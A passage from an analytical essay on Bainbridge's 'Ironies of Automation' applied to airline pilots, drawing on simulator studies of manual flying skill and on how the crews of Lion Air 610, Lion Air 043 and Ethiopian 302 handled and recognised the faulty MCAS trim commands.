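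An accident supports Bainbridge's claim about skill loss only if a pilot once had the skill, went without practice, and flew worse as a result. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, opens with a case that shows how hard this can be to establish. The pilots of an Airbus A321 approaching East Midlands airport in England switched off the autopilot and automatic thrust to fly the approach by hand. The aircraft ended up slightly high, and the pilot at the controls could not stabilise it again. It oscillated about the approach path, lost too much speed and struck its tail on the runway. British investigators judged the pilot's manual flying skill inadequate. Lack of practice could explain this, as Bainbridge's account suggests, but the pilot may never have learned to fly such an approach well.

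### Recent practice and precise control

Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline, most of them in the simulator session that followed their regular licence check. Their experience ranged from 500 to 17,900 hours. Each flew an approach in cloud with one engine shut down and a crosswind. They had no autopilot, no automatic throttle and no flight director, the display that shows pilots which way to steer. When the runway did not come into view, they had to climb away. An examiner scored each pilot, and the simulator recorded the aircraft's path and the control movements.

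The examiners rated 22% of the pilots as merely tolerable, although none of them had failed the licence check. Total flying hours were not significantly related to any measure of performance, but the number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the previous month was. That number ranged from zero to ten and averaged three. Among pilots with the same total hours, those with more recent manual approaches held their airspeed more steadily. The number of recent manual approaches accounted for about a fifth of the variation between pilots in how steadily they held it.

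Ebbatson also analyzed the control movements by frequency, which distinguishes a pilot who makes a few slow adjustments from one who makes many quick ones. Pilots with less recent practice tended to put more energy into the controls. This analysis comes close to measuring what Bainbridge meant by gain and timing, and the result matched her expectation.

There are two reasons for caution. First, of Ebbatson's more than 70 measures, 12 were related to recent practice at the chosen significance level, where chance alone would produce about four. All 12 pointed in the same direction, which makes luck an unlikely explanation, though many of the measures overlap. Second, pilots partly choose how often they fly by hand. In interviews, some described a "catch 22" in which they risked straying outside the airline's limits if they switched off the automation, but would lose skill if they left it on.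 A pilot who already flies badly by hand has more reason to leave it on, so poor skill could cause the lack of practice as well as result from it.

*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, largely avoids this problem, because the airline's route network did more than the pilots' preferences to determine how much they practised. The airline's rostering department randomly selected 126 pilots from its short-haul Airbus A320 and long-haul A340 fleets. A long-haul pilot may spend as many hours in the air as a short-haul one but lands far less often. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, describe the four groups:

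| Group | Pilots | Average total hours | Average landings in past 30 days | Average years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

In the simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown at Munich, in gusty wind and with cloud down to 270 feet. The pilots had to follow the approach beam using only the basic instruments, and the long-haul pilots strayed further from it than the short-haul pilots. A pilot's fleet predicted precision better than anything else, and recent practice mattered more than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school. The long-haul captains had more than four times the hours of the short-haul first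 officers, but this did not make up for flying so few landings.

Comparing the two fleets does not isolate the effect of practice, because they fly different aircraft. Airbus designed the A320 and A340 to handle alike, and the researchers assumed that pilots could fly both with similar precision, but they acknowledged that aircraft type might account for some of the difference.

Haslbeck and Hoermann, with Gontar, analysed the same flights again to see how the pilots had controlled their path. Some corrected constantly, so the aircraft wandered from side to side of the beam, while others settled into a steady offset and left it alone. On the vertical part of the approach, the short-haul pilots flew in the correcting style in 78% of cases and the long-haul pilots in 57%. Bainbridge had predicted that an operator without practice would make the process oscillate, but in this experiment the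 less practised long-haul pilots were more inclined to leave an error uncorrected. The classification compares each pilot's average error with its variation, so it doesn't mean that the short-haul pilots deviated more in absolute terms. Still, tolerating an error is a different failure from overcorrecting, and the difference will matter for the crashes.

More recent evidence comes mainly from surveys and airline data. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) cites an analysis at one large airline in which 30% of pilots made excessive back-and-forth rudder movements after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Bainbridge described this kind of oscillation at takeover, but without a comparison between practised and unpractised pilots, the analysis cannot show that disuse caused it. The same article describes pilots who avoid flying by hand because they fear triggering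 alerts in their airline's flight-data monitoring. According to Massy-Beresford and Broderick's *ICAO Study*, a working group sponsored by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, found many pilots too reliant on automation and weak in basic hand-flying.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if managers found this laughable. Most pilots in Halldale's survey also saw a need for practice on ordinary flights and thought simulator training alone was not enough.

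### What survives better

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a smaller experiment with more reassuring results on pilots' hand-flying skills. It tested 16 American airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. All 16 had trained thoroughly in basic instrument flying, but only 2 ever practised it on the job without the autopilot or the flight director.

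The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact. On the arrival, they missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot on, 11 when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7 with neither aid, but these differences were not statistically significant. They had more trouble during the busy missed approach, where they made speed errors in 12 of 32 cases in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

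The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with hand-flying. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which keeps track of the route, and had the pilots navigate with older radio equipment. Only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the permitted minimum height. They still remembered how to work the radios, but made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out their position and decide what to do next.

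The researchers also introduced instrument faults. In the hardest case, they blocked the tubes that sense airspeed, so every speed display was wrong. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 followed the false speed until the stick shaker went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling indications in their regular training did no better than the others. This is hard to explain by disuse alone, though the practice may have covered only a few familiar faults.

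Casner and colleagues compare their results with a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without any flying. Their hand-eye skills had held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly. That study has an advantage over all the airline experiments because the same people were tested before and after the break. The airline researchers compared different pilots at a single time, or measured pilots against a standard they had presumably once met.

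Casner's results are consistent with those of the other two groups. His team counted an error only when a pilot was more than 10 knots off the assigned speed or 300 feet off the assigned altitude, whereas Ebbatson and the Airbus researchers measured continuous deviations from an ideal path. A pilot could therefore lose a good deal of precision without crossing Casner's thresholds. The experiments suggest that lack of practice reduces fine control but leaves a well-trained pilot able to fly the aircraft. Bainbridge specified that control of gain and timing deteriorates, so on a careful reading she was right about manual skill, but the loss is more modest than the idea of an expert becoming a novice suggests. The navigation errors better fit her separate claim that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often.

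Casner and colleagues add that hand-eye skills last provided that pilots mastered them in the first place, and the finding may not hold for pilots whose early training emphasized them less.

### The trim record of Lion Air 610

On Lion Air 610, two pilots dealt with the same fault, one after the other, using the same kind of switch. KNKT's second-by-second record makes it possible to compare their responses.

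After the flaps came up for the second time, MCAS issued 21 nose-down commands before the captain handed over control. He countered nearly all of them with long nose-up trim inputs, usually lasting 3 to 7 seconds and once 9. His corrections mostly left the trim between 5 and 6.3 units. KNKT's timings for those five minutes add up to roughly 95 seconds of automatic nose-down trim and 120 seconds of nose-up trim by the crew.

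The captain needed the extra time because his switches moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. In the first cycle of the flight, automatic trim moved it by about 0.23 units per second, and the captain moved it back by about 0.18. At those rates, he had to trim for nearly 1.3 seconds to cancel each second of automatic trim, and he did almost exactly that. By these rough figures, his gain and timing were good enough to keep the situation from getting worse, but he was not improving it. In the last minute before he gave up the controls, two of his corrections left the stabilizer at only 4.5 and 4.8 units.

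The first officer's first action was also correct. A second after the captain asked him to take over, he trimmed nose-up for 3 seconds, and the stabilizer was at 5.4 units when the next command came. The following 47 seconds went like this:

| Time (UTC) | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Stabilizer afterwards | Pull on his column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | none | 3.4 units | |
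| 23:31:08 | | 1 second | 3.5 units | |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 1 second | 2.9 units | 65 pounds |
| 23:31:19 | | 4 seconds | 3.4 units | |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | none | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 23:31:36 | | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | none | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |

He trimmed for 2 more seconds at 23:31:46, shortly before the recording ended. From the first of these commands on, he applied 10 seconds of nose-up trim against 23 seconds of nose-down trim. At the captain's earlier rate, undoing the first command alone would have taken about 11 seconds of trim, but he responded to it with one second.

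The first officer's corrections went in the right direction but were far too small. This does not look much like the loss of refinement that the experiments measured, although it could be taken for a failure of gain. Ebbatson's less practised pilots moved the controls more, and their airspeed varied slightly, whereas the first officer let a large error grow while he pulled against it on the column. KNKT says that flight crews commonly react to a heavy column by trimming adequately. It concludes that the captain had learned from training or experience that sustained nose-up trim was needed, and that the first officer had not.

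The comparison is unfair to the first officer in one respect. The captain had learned over 21 cycles, if only by feel, how much trim each one needed, while the first officer had been busy with the checklist and the radio. The captain said nothing about the trim when he handed over control, and the next command began 6 seconds after the first officer confirmed that he had it. When the first officer said that the aircraft was flying down, the captain was busy on the radio and answered that it was OK.

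A pilot did not need an unusually poor record to struggle with this fault. On the previous evening's flight, Lion Air 043, the first officer also found the column too heavy to hold, even though his captain had told him to retrim. The captain saved that flight by using the cutout switches.

### Lost skill or skill never secured

Both pilots on flight 610 had plenty of flying hours. The captain, aged 31, had 6,028 hours, 5,176 of them on the 737. The first officer, aged 41, had 5,174 hours, 4,286 of them on the 737. The first officer had flown more than the captain in the previous 90 days (186 hours against 148) but less in the last 30 (33 hours against 80).

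These figures cover all flying, and airline pilots normally leave most of that to the autopilot, so a rough estimate of landings is more informative. The accident aircraft had averaged about two hours per flight since it was new. If the first officer's flights were about that long and he flew every second one himself, he would have made about 15 landings a month over those three months, although only about 8 in the last. That would put him much closer to the well-practised short-haul pilots in *Flying the Needles* than to the long-haul ones. He may still have flown very little of each approach by hand, so the estimate cannot rule out disuse, but it does mean that disuse cannot be assumed.

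His training record, which shows difficulties from early on, suggests a different explanation. On 25 June 2013 he failed a simulator check after missing a descent on an approach, and the assessor also noted that he had trouble understanding the sequence of the automatic flight system. At a check two weeks later, he received remarks on 15 items, including that his stall recovery needed more power and more force. Three days after that, he needed four attempts to handle an engine failure after take-off satisfactorily, and an instructor wrote that he tended to fixate and lose awareness. He passed his type rating check on 17 July.

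The remarks continued after he qualified. In June 2014 an instructor recorded a "major problem" on the last part of the approach, and wrote that he was rushing and should handle the control column gently, with small corrections. In July 2014 he failed to identify the right emergency checklist. In February 2016 he had difficulty keeping the aircraft straight on the final course, and that August he had difficulty controlling it in manual flight, although his recurrent check on the same day was satisfactory overall. In April 2017 an instructor wrote that he had trouble with stall recovery because he misunderstood its basic principle. Other remarks in 2017 and 2018 were about his slow instrument scanning and need for better situational awareness.

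The instructor's comment about "small corrections" is close to Bainbridge's point about gain, but the instructor made it less than a year after the first officer had qualified on the aircraft. The first officer had trouble with the skill in that first year and for years afterwards, which suggests that he never properly learned it. If the skill had decayed, one would expect good early results followed by a decline.

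The two explanations can overlap. The first officer passed his checks, so examiners thought him good enough at those times, but disuse probably does the most damage to skills that a pilot has barely mastered, since retention in Casner's study depended on initial mastery. His record could therefore reflect weak learning followed by some decay, and it isn't enough to distinguish the two.

Training records also lean toward criticism, because instructors use them to note what needs to improve, and KNKT selected the remarks that seemed relevant after the crash. The captain handled the trim well for five minutes, yet in 2015 an examiner had noted that his poor technique in a stall exercise set off the stick shaker a second time. To know whether the first officer's file was unusual, one would have to compare it with the files of other Lion Air first officers who never encountered this fault.

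Lion Air responded to such deficiencies with extra briefings or rehearsals. The deficiencies returned, from which KNKT infers that this did not work. This is consistent with Bainbridge's view that operators can learn accurate fast reactions only on a high-fidelity simulator. Her remedy of simulator training fits this case, though her explanation of why operators lack skill may not apply.

### Ethiopian 302 and the investigators' dispute

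The captain of Ethiopian 302 also trimmed too little. He made two corrections, of 2 and 9 seconds, and the stabilizer was at only 2.3 units when the crew cut power to the electric trim. At the rate the Lion Air captain achieved, he would have needed about 13 more seconds of trim to return it to 4.6 units, where it was when MCAS first activated.

This looks like what the Lion Air first officer did, but the timing suggests another reason for the second shortfall. The crew moved the cutout switches about 16 seconds after the second command began, so the captain's 9 seconds of trimming must have ended shortly before they cut the power, or as they did so. He may have stopped because he and the first officer had decided to use the cutout switches. If so, his mistake was in the order of the steps and had little to do with his manual skill. The first input, of 2 seconds, is harder to explain this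 way.

Investigators disagreed about how much the pilots' manual flying skill mattered. The final report from Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau, published on 26 December 2022, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, triggered by false angle-of-attack data. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces the probable cause statement, which also calls the activation of MCAS "unrecoverable" and does not mention the pilots.

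The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, both published separate comments, which Flightradar24 calls highly unusual. The NTSB (2022) released its comments on 27 December because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of its report. The NTSB's main complaint, which it repeated in January (NTSB, 2023), was that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. Neither agency disputed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but both wanted the crew's performance considered as well.

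The Lion Air flights are the best evidence against the Ethiopian bureau's use of the word "unrecoverable". The captain of Lion Air 610 faced the same false commands and kept the aircraft under control for more than five minutes with the trim switches alone, and the crew of Lion Air 043 landed. On Ethiopian 302, the pilots would have needed much less force on the column if they had used the switches more fully before the cutout. Leaving this out of the probable cause also gives airlines less reason to ask what their pilots need to practise.

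The Ethiopian bureau also has a good answer to the Americans and the French. The Ethiopian pilots cut the power to the trim motor, the main step in the published procedure, 38 seconds after the first false command. By that measure they were the quickest of the three crews, and much quicker than the crew of Lion Air 043, who survived. The NTSB's own 2019 report found that Boeing did not adequately consider how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. If Boeing's design required pilots to perform better than most crews were likely to, calling the crew's performance a cause does little to explain the crash.

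The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests. MCAS created the emergency, but better trimming would probably have given the crew more time and might have saved the aircraft. A complete account needs to include the pilots' trimming and the reasons it fell short.

Bainbridge's claim is an answer to that last question, but neither side of the dispute settles it. Even if the NTSB and the BEA are entirely right about the crew, a captain may trim too little because his skill has faded, because he never learned to hold the switch until the column goes light, because a stick shaker and disagreeing instruments have taken up his attention, or because he believes another step will solve the problem. Only the first of these is an effect of disuse, and poor performance is equally good evidence for the other three.

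To show that disuse had weakened a pilot's skill, investigators would need evidence that he had once flown well by hand, a record of how much he had hand-flown recently, and some sign that his flying had worsened in between. The total hours listed in accident reports are a poor substitute, since they did not predict how well pilots flew in Ebbatson's experiment. The Lion Air first officer's file, the most detailed evidence on either crew, records problems from the start and no clear decline. Bainbridge's claim about manual skill has reasonable experimental support, but these two crashes are not good examples of it.

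## Recognising the fault

Cutting the power to the trim motor takes no special manual skill. Yet the crew of Lion Air 610 never used the cutout switches, and the crew of Lion Air 043 took nearly four minutes to do so. Both crews first had to work out that they needed to use the switches. Bainbridge treated this kind of diagnosis as separate from manual skill, and thought automation weakened both.

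### Knowledge that comes from use

Bainbridge starts with operators who have taught themselves to control a plant. They use their beliefs about how the process can behave to think of strategies to try. When something unusual happens, they can invent a successful new strategy only if those beliefs are adequate.

Watching automation does little to maintain the knowledge operators need to recognise a fault. People retrieve knowledge efficiently from long-term memory only if they use it often, which is why it is hard to recall a subject they passed a school exam in and have not thought about since. They also develop this kind of knowledge only by acting on it and finding out whether it worked. Bainbridge did not expect classroom teaching to be enough without practical exercises. Trainees would probably not understand much of what they heard, because they would have no framework to make it meaningful.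 They would not remember much of it either, because they had not connected it with the points in the task where they would need it.

Simulators can supply some of the missing practice. Bainbridge thought simple pictures of a control panel were adequate for teaching people to detect some faults, provided that the panel settles into a distinctive state and there is time to wait for it. If people can identify a fault only from changes over time, they need a simulator that reproduces those changes. A false MCAS command is one of these faults, because its distinctive sign is the rhythm of trim movements and pauses. A still picture of the cockpit might show an ordinary trim wheel and stabilizer position.

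Instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the system will behave if that fault has never happened. Bainbridge concluded that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Instructors can still present trainees with rare events without warning, and trainees can practise solving problems with the information they have.

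Bainbridge did not think written procedures were a solution. They cannot cover every possibility, so managers expect the operator to notice when a procedure does not fit and to fill in the gaps. She called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then "put them in the system to provide intelligence". Mohrmann (2026) finds the same tension in airline flying, where pilots must follow procedures but also adapt when circumstances require it, and proposes a new concept of the pilot's role that combines the two.

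### A checklist for a different fault

Bainbridge accepted practised responses only if the training covered every category of failure. The runaway stabilizer procedure, one such response, covered a fault that differed from a false MCAS command in several ways.

*The Skill Assumption* (Van Paassen, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) examines the wording of the runaway stabilizer checklist, which begins with the condition that uncommanded stabilizer movement "occurs continuously". This describes the runaways of older aircraft, in which a trim switch stuck or an electrical relay stayed closed, and the stabilizer kept moving steadily in the same direction after the pilot released the switch. Usually nothing else was wrong. MCAS could start when neither pilot had touched the trim. It moved the stabilizer in bursts, and after a pilot's correction it moved the stabilizer the opposite way, so on a strict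 reading the checklist did not apply.

Uncommanded stabilizer movement was a weak warning by itself. On every recent 737, an older automatic function called the speed trim system also moves the stabilizer during manual flight, in bursts of several seconds. Pilots therefore see and hear the trim wheels turning by themselves on ordinary flights, and have good reason to learn to ignore them. One of van Paassen's co-authors, a KLM pilot, had found that these movements can also seem to go the wrong way when a pilot wants to speed up or slow down. To spot a false MCAS command, a pilot has to notice that a familiar movement is lasting too long or coming back too often.

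Bainbridge's irony about instructions describes part of what happened on Lion Air 610. When the speed readings disagreed, the first officer turned to the checklist for unreliable airspeed, as he had been trained to do. But no checklist included an instruction to deal with the stabilizer first, and Boeing was relying on the crew to work that out.

The irony fits less well in another respect, because an instruction that would have stopped MCAS did exist. The NTSB, quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, maintained that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures of the time. On this view, the pilots had to choose the right instruction, which takes less judgement than inventing a response. The published steps stopped helping only on Ethiopian 302, after the crew had cut power to the electric trim and found that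 they could not trim by hand.

### Steps without a trigger

To explain why trained pilots might not start a checklist they know, van Paassen and colleagues use a scheme that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983, the same year as "Ironies of Automation". Rasmussen divided human behaviour into three levels:

- **Skill-based behaviour** consists of smooth, automatic patterns of perception and movement, such as flying an aircraft by hand.
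- **Rule-based behaviour** is a stored routine that a familiar cue sets off. Rasmussen called the cue a sign. The routine may be a written checklist, but more often it is just a habit.
- **Knowledge-based behaviour** is reasoning. When no routine fits, a person has to identify what is going on, decide on a goal and plan how to reach it, which is slow, laborious and prone to error.

Van Paassen gives an example of the middle level. He opened the dishwasher to load it, felt warm, humid air coming out, and emptied it instead. He had learned to treat the warm air as a sign, so he did not have to reason about whether someone had run the machine.

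In Rasmussen's diagram, people form signs at the level of skill. A pattern can set off a routine only after they have learned from experience to perceive it. To carry out a memory item, a pilot must therefore know the steps and recognise almost instinctively when to begin them. Van Paassen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that both accident crews knew the steps, but argue that the crews had not learned to recognise when to begin. The crews' conversion to the MAX had consisted of a course on a tablet, and Boeing's training material did not treat MCAS as a topic of its own. Since they had never experienced the pattern, they had to identify it by reasoning while other alarms distracted them.

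Van Paassen recalls watching videos, as a trainee, of a flight experiment in a Swearingen Metro, a small turboprop whose trim ran away several times. The pilots had become used to the fault and quickly pulled the circuit breaker, cycled the trim switches and pushed the breaker back in. Bainbridge had noted that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of experience in controlling the process and thinking about it, and the Metro pilots seem to have learned from repeated trim faults in the same way. The 737's trim was reliable enough that its pilots did not get this practice.

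Clewley and Nixon (2020), in *Penguins, Birds, and Pilot Knowledge*, reach a similar view from research on how people sort things into categories. People recognise typical members of a category more easily than untypical ones, so they identify a robin as a bird faster than they do a penguin. Clewley and Nixon surveyed 118 pilots at a European short-haul airline to find out whether this also applies to safety events. Seventy of the pilots rated how typical three kinds of unstable approach were on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating was 5.8 for an approach flown too fast, 4.9 for one with too high a rate of descent, and 4.7 for one with the engines at idle. All three break the airline's criteria for a safe approach, but pilots evidently think of the fast approach more readily than the other two.

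Clewley and Nixon mention both MAX crashes as cases in which pilots did not recognise an event, and a false MCAS command does seem to be an atypical example of a runaway stabilizer. But their survey supports that reading only indirectly. It measured what pilots thought of written descriptions of approaches, none of which involved trim, and did not test whether pilots respond more slowly to less typical events in flight.

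Van Paassen's analysis is also an interpretation of the accident record, and two of the three crews complicate it. On Lion Air 043, someone did recognise the pattern as a runaway stabilizer. Van Paassen and colleagues credit the off-duty pilot in the observer's seat, who may have had more attention to spare because he was not flying, while KNKT credits the captain. Either way, the crew needed 12 MCAS activations to make the diagnosis, which is about what one would expect of people working at Rasmussen's slowest level. The Ethiopian crew fit the analysis less well, because they reached for the switches within 38 seconds.

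### What the crews knew about MCAS

Neither Lion Air crew had any information about MCAS, but the Ethiopian pilots had access to a warning issued after the first crash. According to Aviation Week, regulators around the world, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to give MAX pilots Boeing's instructions on uncommanded stabilizer movement, but did not order formal training. Ethiopian Airlines sent its pilots the material through Logipad, an electronic document system. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, objected that the airline used no other channel and could not tell through Logipad whether its crews had read or understood the material.

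| Flight | Information about MCAS | Time from first MCAS command to cutout | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043 | None | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Crew trimmed by hand and landed |
| Lion Air 610 | None | Never, in more than 9 minutes | Crashed |
| Ethiopian 302 | Boeing bulletin and FAA directive, sent electronically | 38 seconds | Crew could not trim by hand, restored power and crashed |

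The informed crew was by far the quickest. The first officer, who had only about 300 hours of flying experience according to the BEA, suggested using the switches. This is some evidence that a written description can help pilots recognise a fault they have never seen, which is more than Bainbridge or van Paassen would lead one to expect. The crew still did not respond in the near-instinctive way that a memory item calls for, since the first MCAS command ran its full course and a second was under way before they acted.

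The crew also carried out only part of the procedure. Pilots are supposed to disengage the automatic throttle before using the cutout switches. The stall recovery procedure had already called for this step when the stick shaker started, as had the unreliable airspeed checklist when the two speed readings disagreed. The BEA found that the crew began neither of these properly and left the automatic throttle engaged, with take-off thrust still set. As the speed rose, the forces on the column and the hand wheel increased until the pilots could not manage either. The captain also used the electric trim too little, although the bulletin had mentioned it.

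So the crew remembered the most distinctive step but missed less conspicuous ones that would have made it work. That counts against van Paassen's assumption that both crews knew the steps and lacked only the trigger, since this crew had the trigger and still missed some of the steps. Bainbridge predicted roughly this for what people have read about but never practised. However, stress could have had the same effect on a well-practised crew, and the BEA suspected that the captain's stress grew rapidly from the moment the stick shaker started.

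The comparison is weak evidence. Only one crew had been informed, and nobody has shown that its pilots were thinking of the bulletin. The first officer may have remembered the ordinary checklist instead. The flights also differed in ways that affect how soon a pilot would think of the switches. The captain of Lion Air 610 kept bringing the trim back, which may have made the problem seem manageable, whereas the Ethiopian captain already had to pull very hard on the column during the first command.

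None of the three crews had practised this fault in a simulator. Their flights allow a rough comparison between pilots who had information about it and pilots who had none, but Bainbridge's claim is about what practice adds, and only experiments have tested that.

### Experiments on surprise

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether pilots can use their training when an emergency looks different from the ones they practised. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes their experiment, in which 18 working Boeing 747 pilots flew a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented in the way pilots practise them, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies were presented in unfamiliar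 ways. Geven thought this happened because routine drills do not teach pilots to recognise an emergency in its many forms, which is a skill they have to learn.

This is close to van Paassen's distinction between the steps and the trigger. Clewley and Nixon draw on the same experiment when they warn that training can create an illusion of recognition. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is an engine failure can respond perfectly without needing to recognise it, and an examiner cannot tell whether the pilot would have recognised the failure unprompted.

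Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that Casner's team did not report checking whether the unfamiliar versions had surprised the pilots. Their experiment was better controlled. Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours, received a briefing on stall recovery and practised it in a moving simulator. Each pilot then met the same stall twice, once expected and once not. The researchers caused the stall by adding a sudden tailwind, which cut the airspeed by 75 knots in 5 seconds, and by secretly moving the trim nose-up.

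For the expected stall, the pilots knew that something would stall the aircraft as they passed a landmark. For the unexpected one, the researchers told them that a new part of the experiment had begun, about illusions of motion, and asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles just as the stall began. Half the pilots had the surprise first and half had it second. The researchers then checked the recordings for four elements of the recovery:

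| Element of the recovery | Pilots who managed it, stall expected | Pilots who managed it, stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaging the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Starting by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushing promptly and long enough to prevent further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Using the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen of the pilots met fewer of these criteria when the stall surprised them, and none met more. Their average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although part of that delay came from looking away from the instruments. They handled the throttle and trim less well, among other things, and the crew of Ethiopian 302 also had trouble with both. The resemblance is suggestive at most, because the simulated aircraft had stalled, which Ethiopian 302 had not, and it needed trim in the opposite direction.

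The experiment by Landman and colleagues shows that surprise can disrupt a recently practised procedure, but it does not show that this usually leads to disaster. All 20 pilots recovered from both stalls without coming near a critical safety limit, and they lost on average only 186 feet more altitude when surprised. Many had trouble with the procedure even when they knew the stall was coming, so the short practice session had not made them proficient, and full proficiency might have protected them against the surprise.

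*Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* (2025), by Peng, Niu and colleagues, extends this work to student pilots with around 240 flying hours. In a single-engine simulator, 27 students deviated about 14% more from their assigned heading, altitude and speed during an unexpected stall than when some of their instruments failed. In a less familiar twin-engine simulator, 25 students showed a much larger difference between an engine failure and an instrument failure. The paper concludes that familiarity reduces the effect of urgent events. But a stall or an engine failure pushes an aircraft off its path whoever is flying, and the two experiments used different emergencies as well as different aircraft, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between the experiments comes from familiarity.

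### Practising recognition

If predictable drills teach only the response, less predictable ones might also teach recognition. The Dutch researchers who ran the stall experiment tested this with another 20 airline pilots, in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. All 20 practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour. Ten knew in advance what would fail, and repeated each failure several times before moving on to the next. The other ten practised the failures in mixed order, with changes in the timing, the wind and the side affected, and at the start of each pair of runs they knew only that something would go wrong.

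The final test combined the failures in a new way. One engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the other eight in the predictable group lost control in flight. Varied practice had made pilots slower to identify the failures during training, but it gave them an understanding they could apply to a new situation.

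This is a large effect for such a small change in training, and it supports Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies and to let the instructor know more than the trainee. But each group had only ten pilots, and they were tested straight after the practice, so the experiment cannot show how big the benefit would be in an airline or how long it would last.

The researchers also gave both groups an unexpected fault unrelated to their practice. From lift-off, the displayed airspeed fell further and further below the true airspeed. Pilots with varied practice took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem, and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but there was no sign that unpredictable training had made the pilots better at unfamiliar faults in general. It helped with new versions of the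 kinds of failure they had practised. Bainbridge's condition that training must cover every category of failure therefore still matters, even when the training is varied.

Landman (2023) studied another feature of ordinary drills, the demand that pilots respond at once. One group of pilots brought on stalls themselves and experienced how they develop, while another started from a paused situation and had to recover immediately. In a later surprise test, the pilots who had let the stalls develop pushed the nose down less aggressively, although they also felt more time pressure. They recognised the cues of a stall somewhat better, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. An exercise that always begins with the correct response may give pilots too little chance to learn what the fault looks like as it develops.

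To prepare pilots for MCAS, an airline would probably have had to run an unannounced training exercise in which the stabilizer moved in bursts while the stick shaker ran and the airspeeds disagreed. No airline could have designed that exercise before October 2018, because Boeing had not told airlines about MCAS. Afterwards they had the bulletin's description of the pattern. Simulators were another obstacle, since van Paassen and colleagues report that the 737 simulators of the time needed significant upgrades before their trim forces came close to the real ones. Even an imperfect simulator could have shown pilots the timing of the stabilizer's movements, but in the four months between the crashes regulators required airlines only to pass on the text.

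## Knowing what the aircraft and its automation are doing

A pilot who has learned to recognise a fault still has to know what the aircraft is doing when the fault occurs. Bainbridge thought operators lose track of this when they monitor automation instead of controlling the process themselves. But the MAX pilots were flying by hand whenever MCAS acted and were still badly confused, so inattention while monitoring automation cannot be the whole explanation.

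### Working storage and monitoring

Bainbridge described working storage as more complex than the short-term memory that holds a telephone number. It contains the predictions and decisions operators have already made about the process they control, including what they plan to do next, rather than raw readings. A pilot in a climb, for example, expects a certain speed and a certain feel in the column, and notices when either is wrong.

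People need time to build up this knowledge. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly from automation doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge thought operators could not watch automation closely enough to keep up to date with what it was doing, and cited Norman Mackworth's wartime research on vigilance. In his best-known experiment, people watched a pointer step round a dial and had to report an occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge concluded that detecting rare faults requires an audible alarm. But then someone must notice when the alarm stops working, and operators don't closely watch equipment that has worked well for a long time. Some managers made operators keep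 a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

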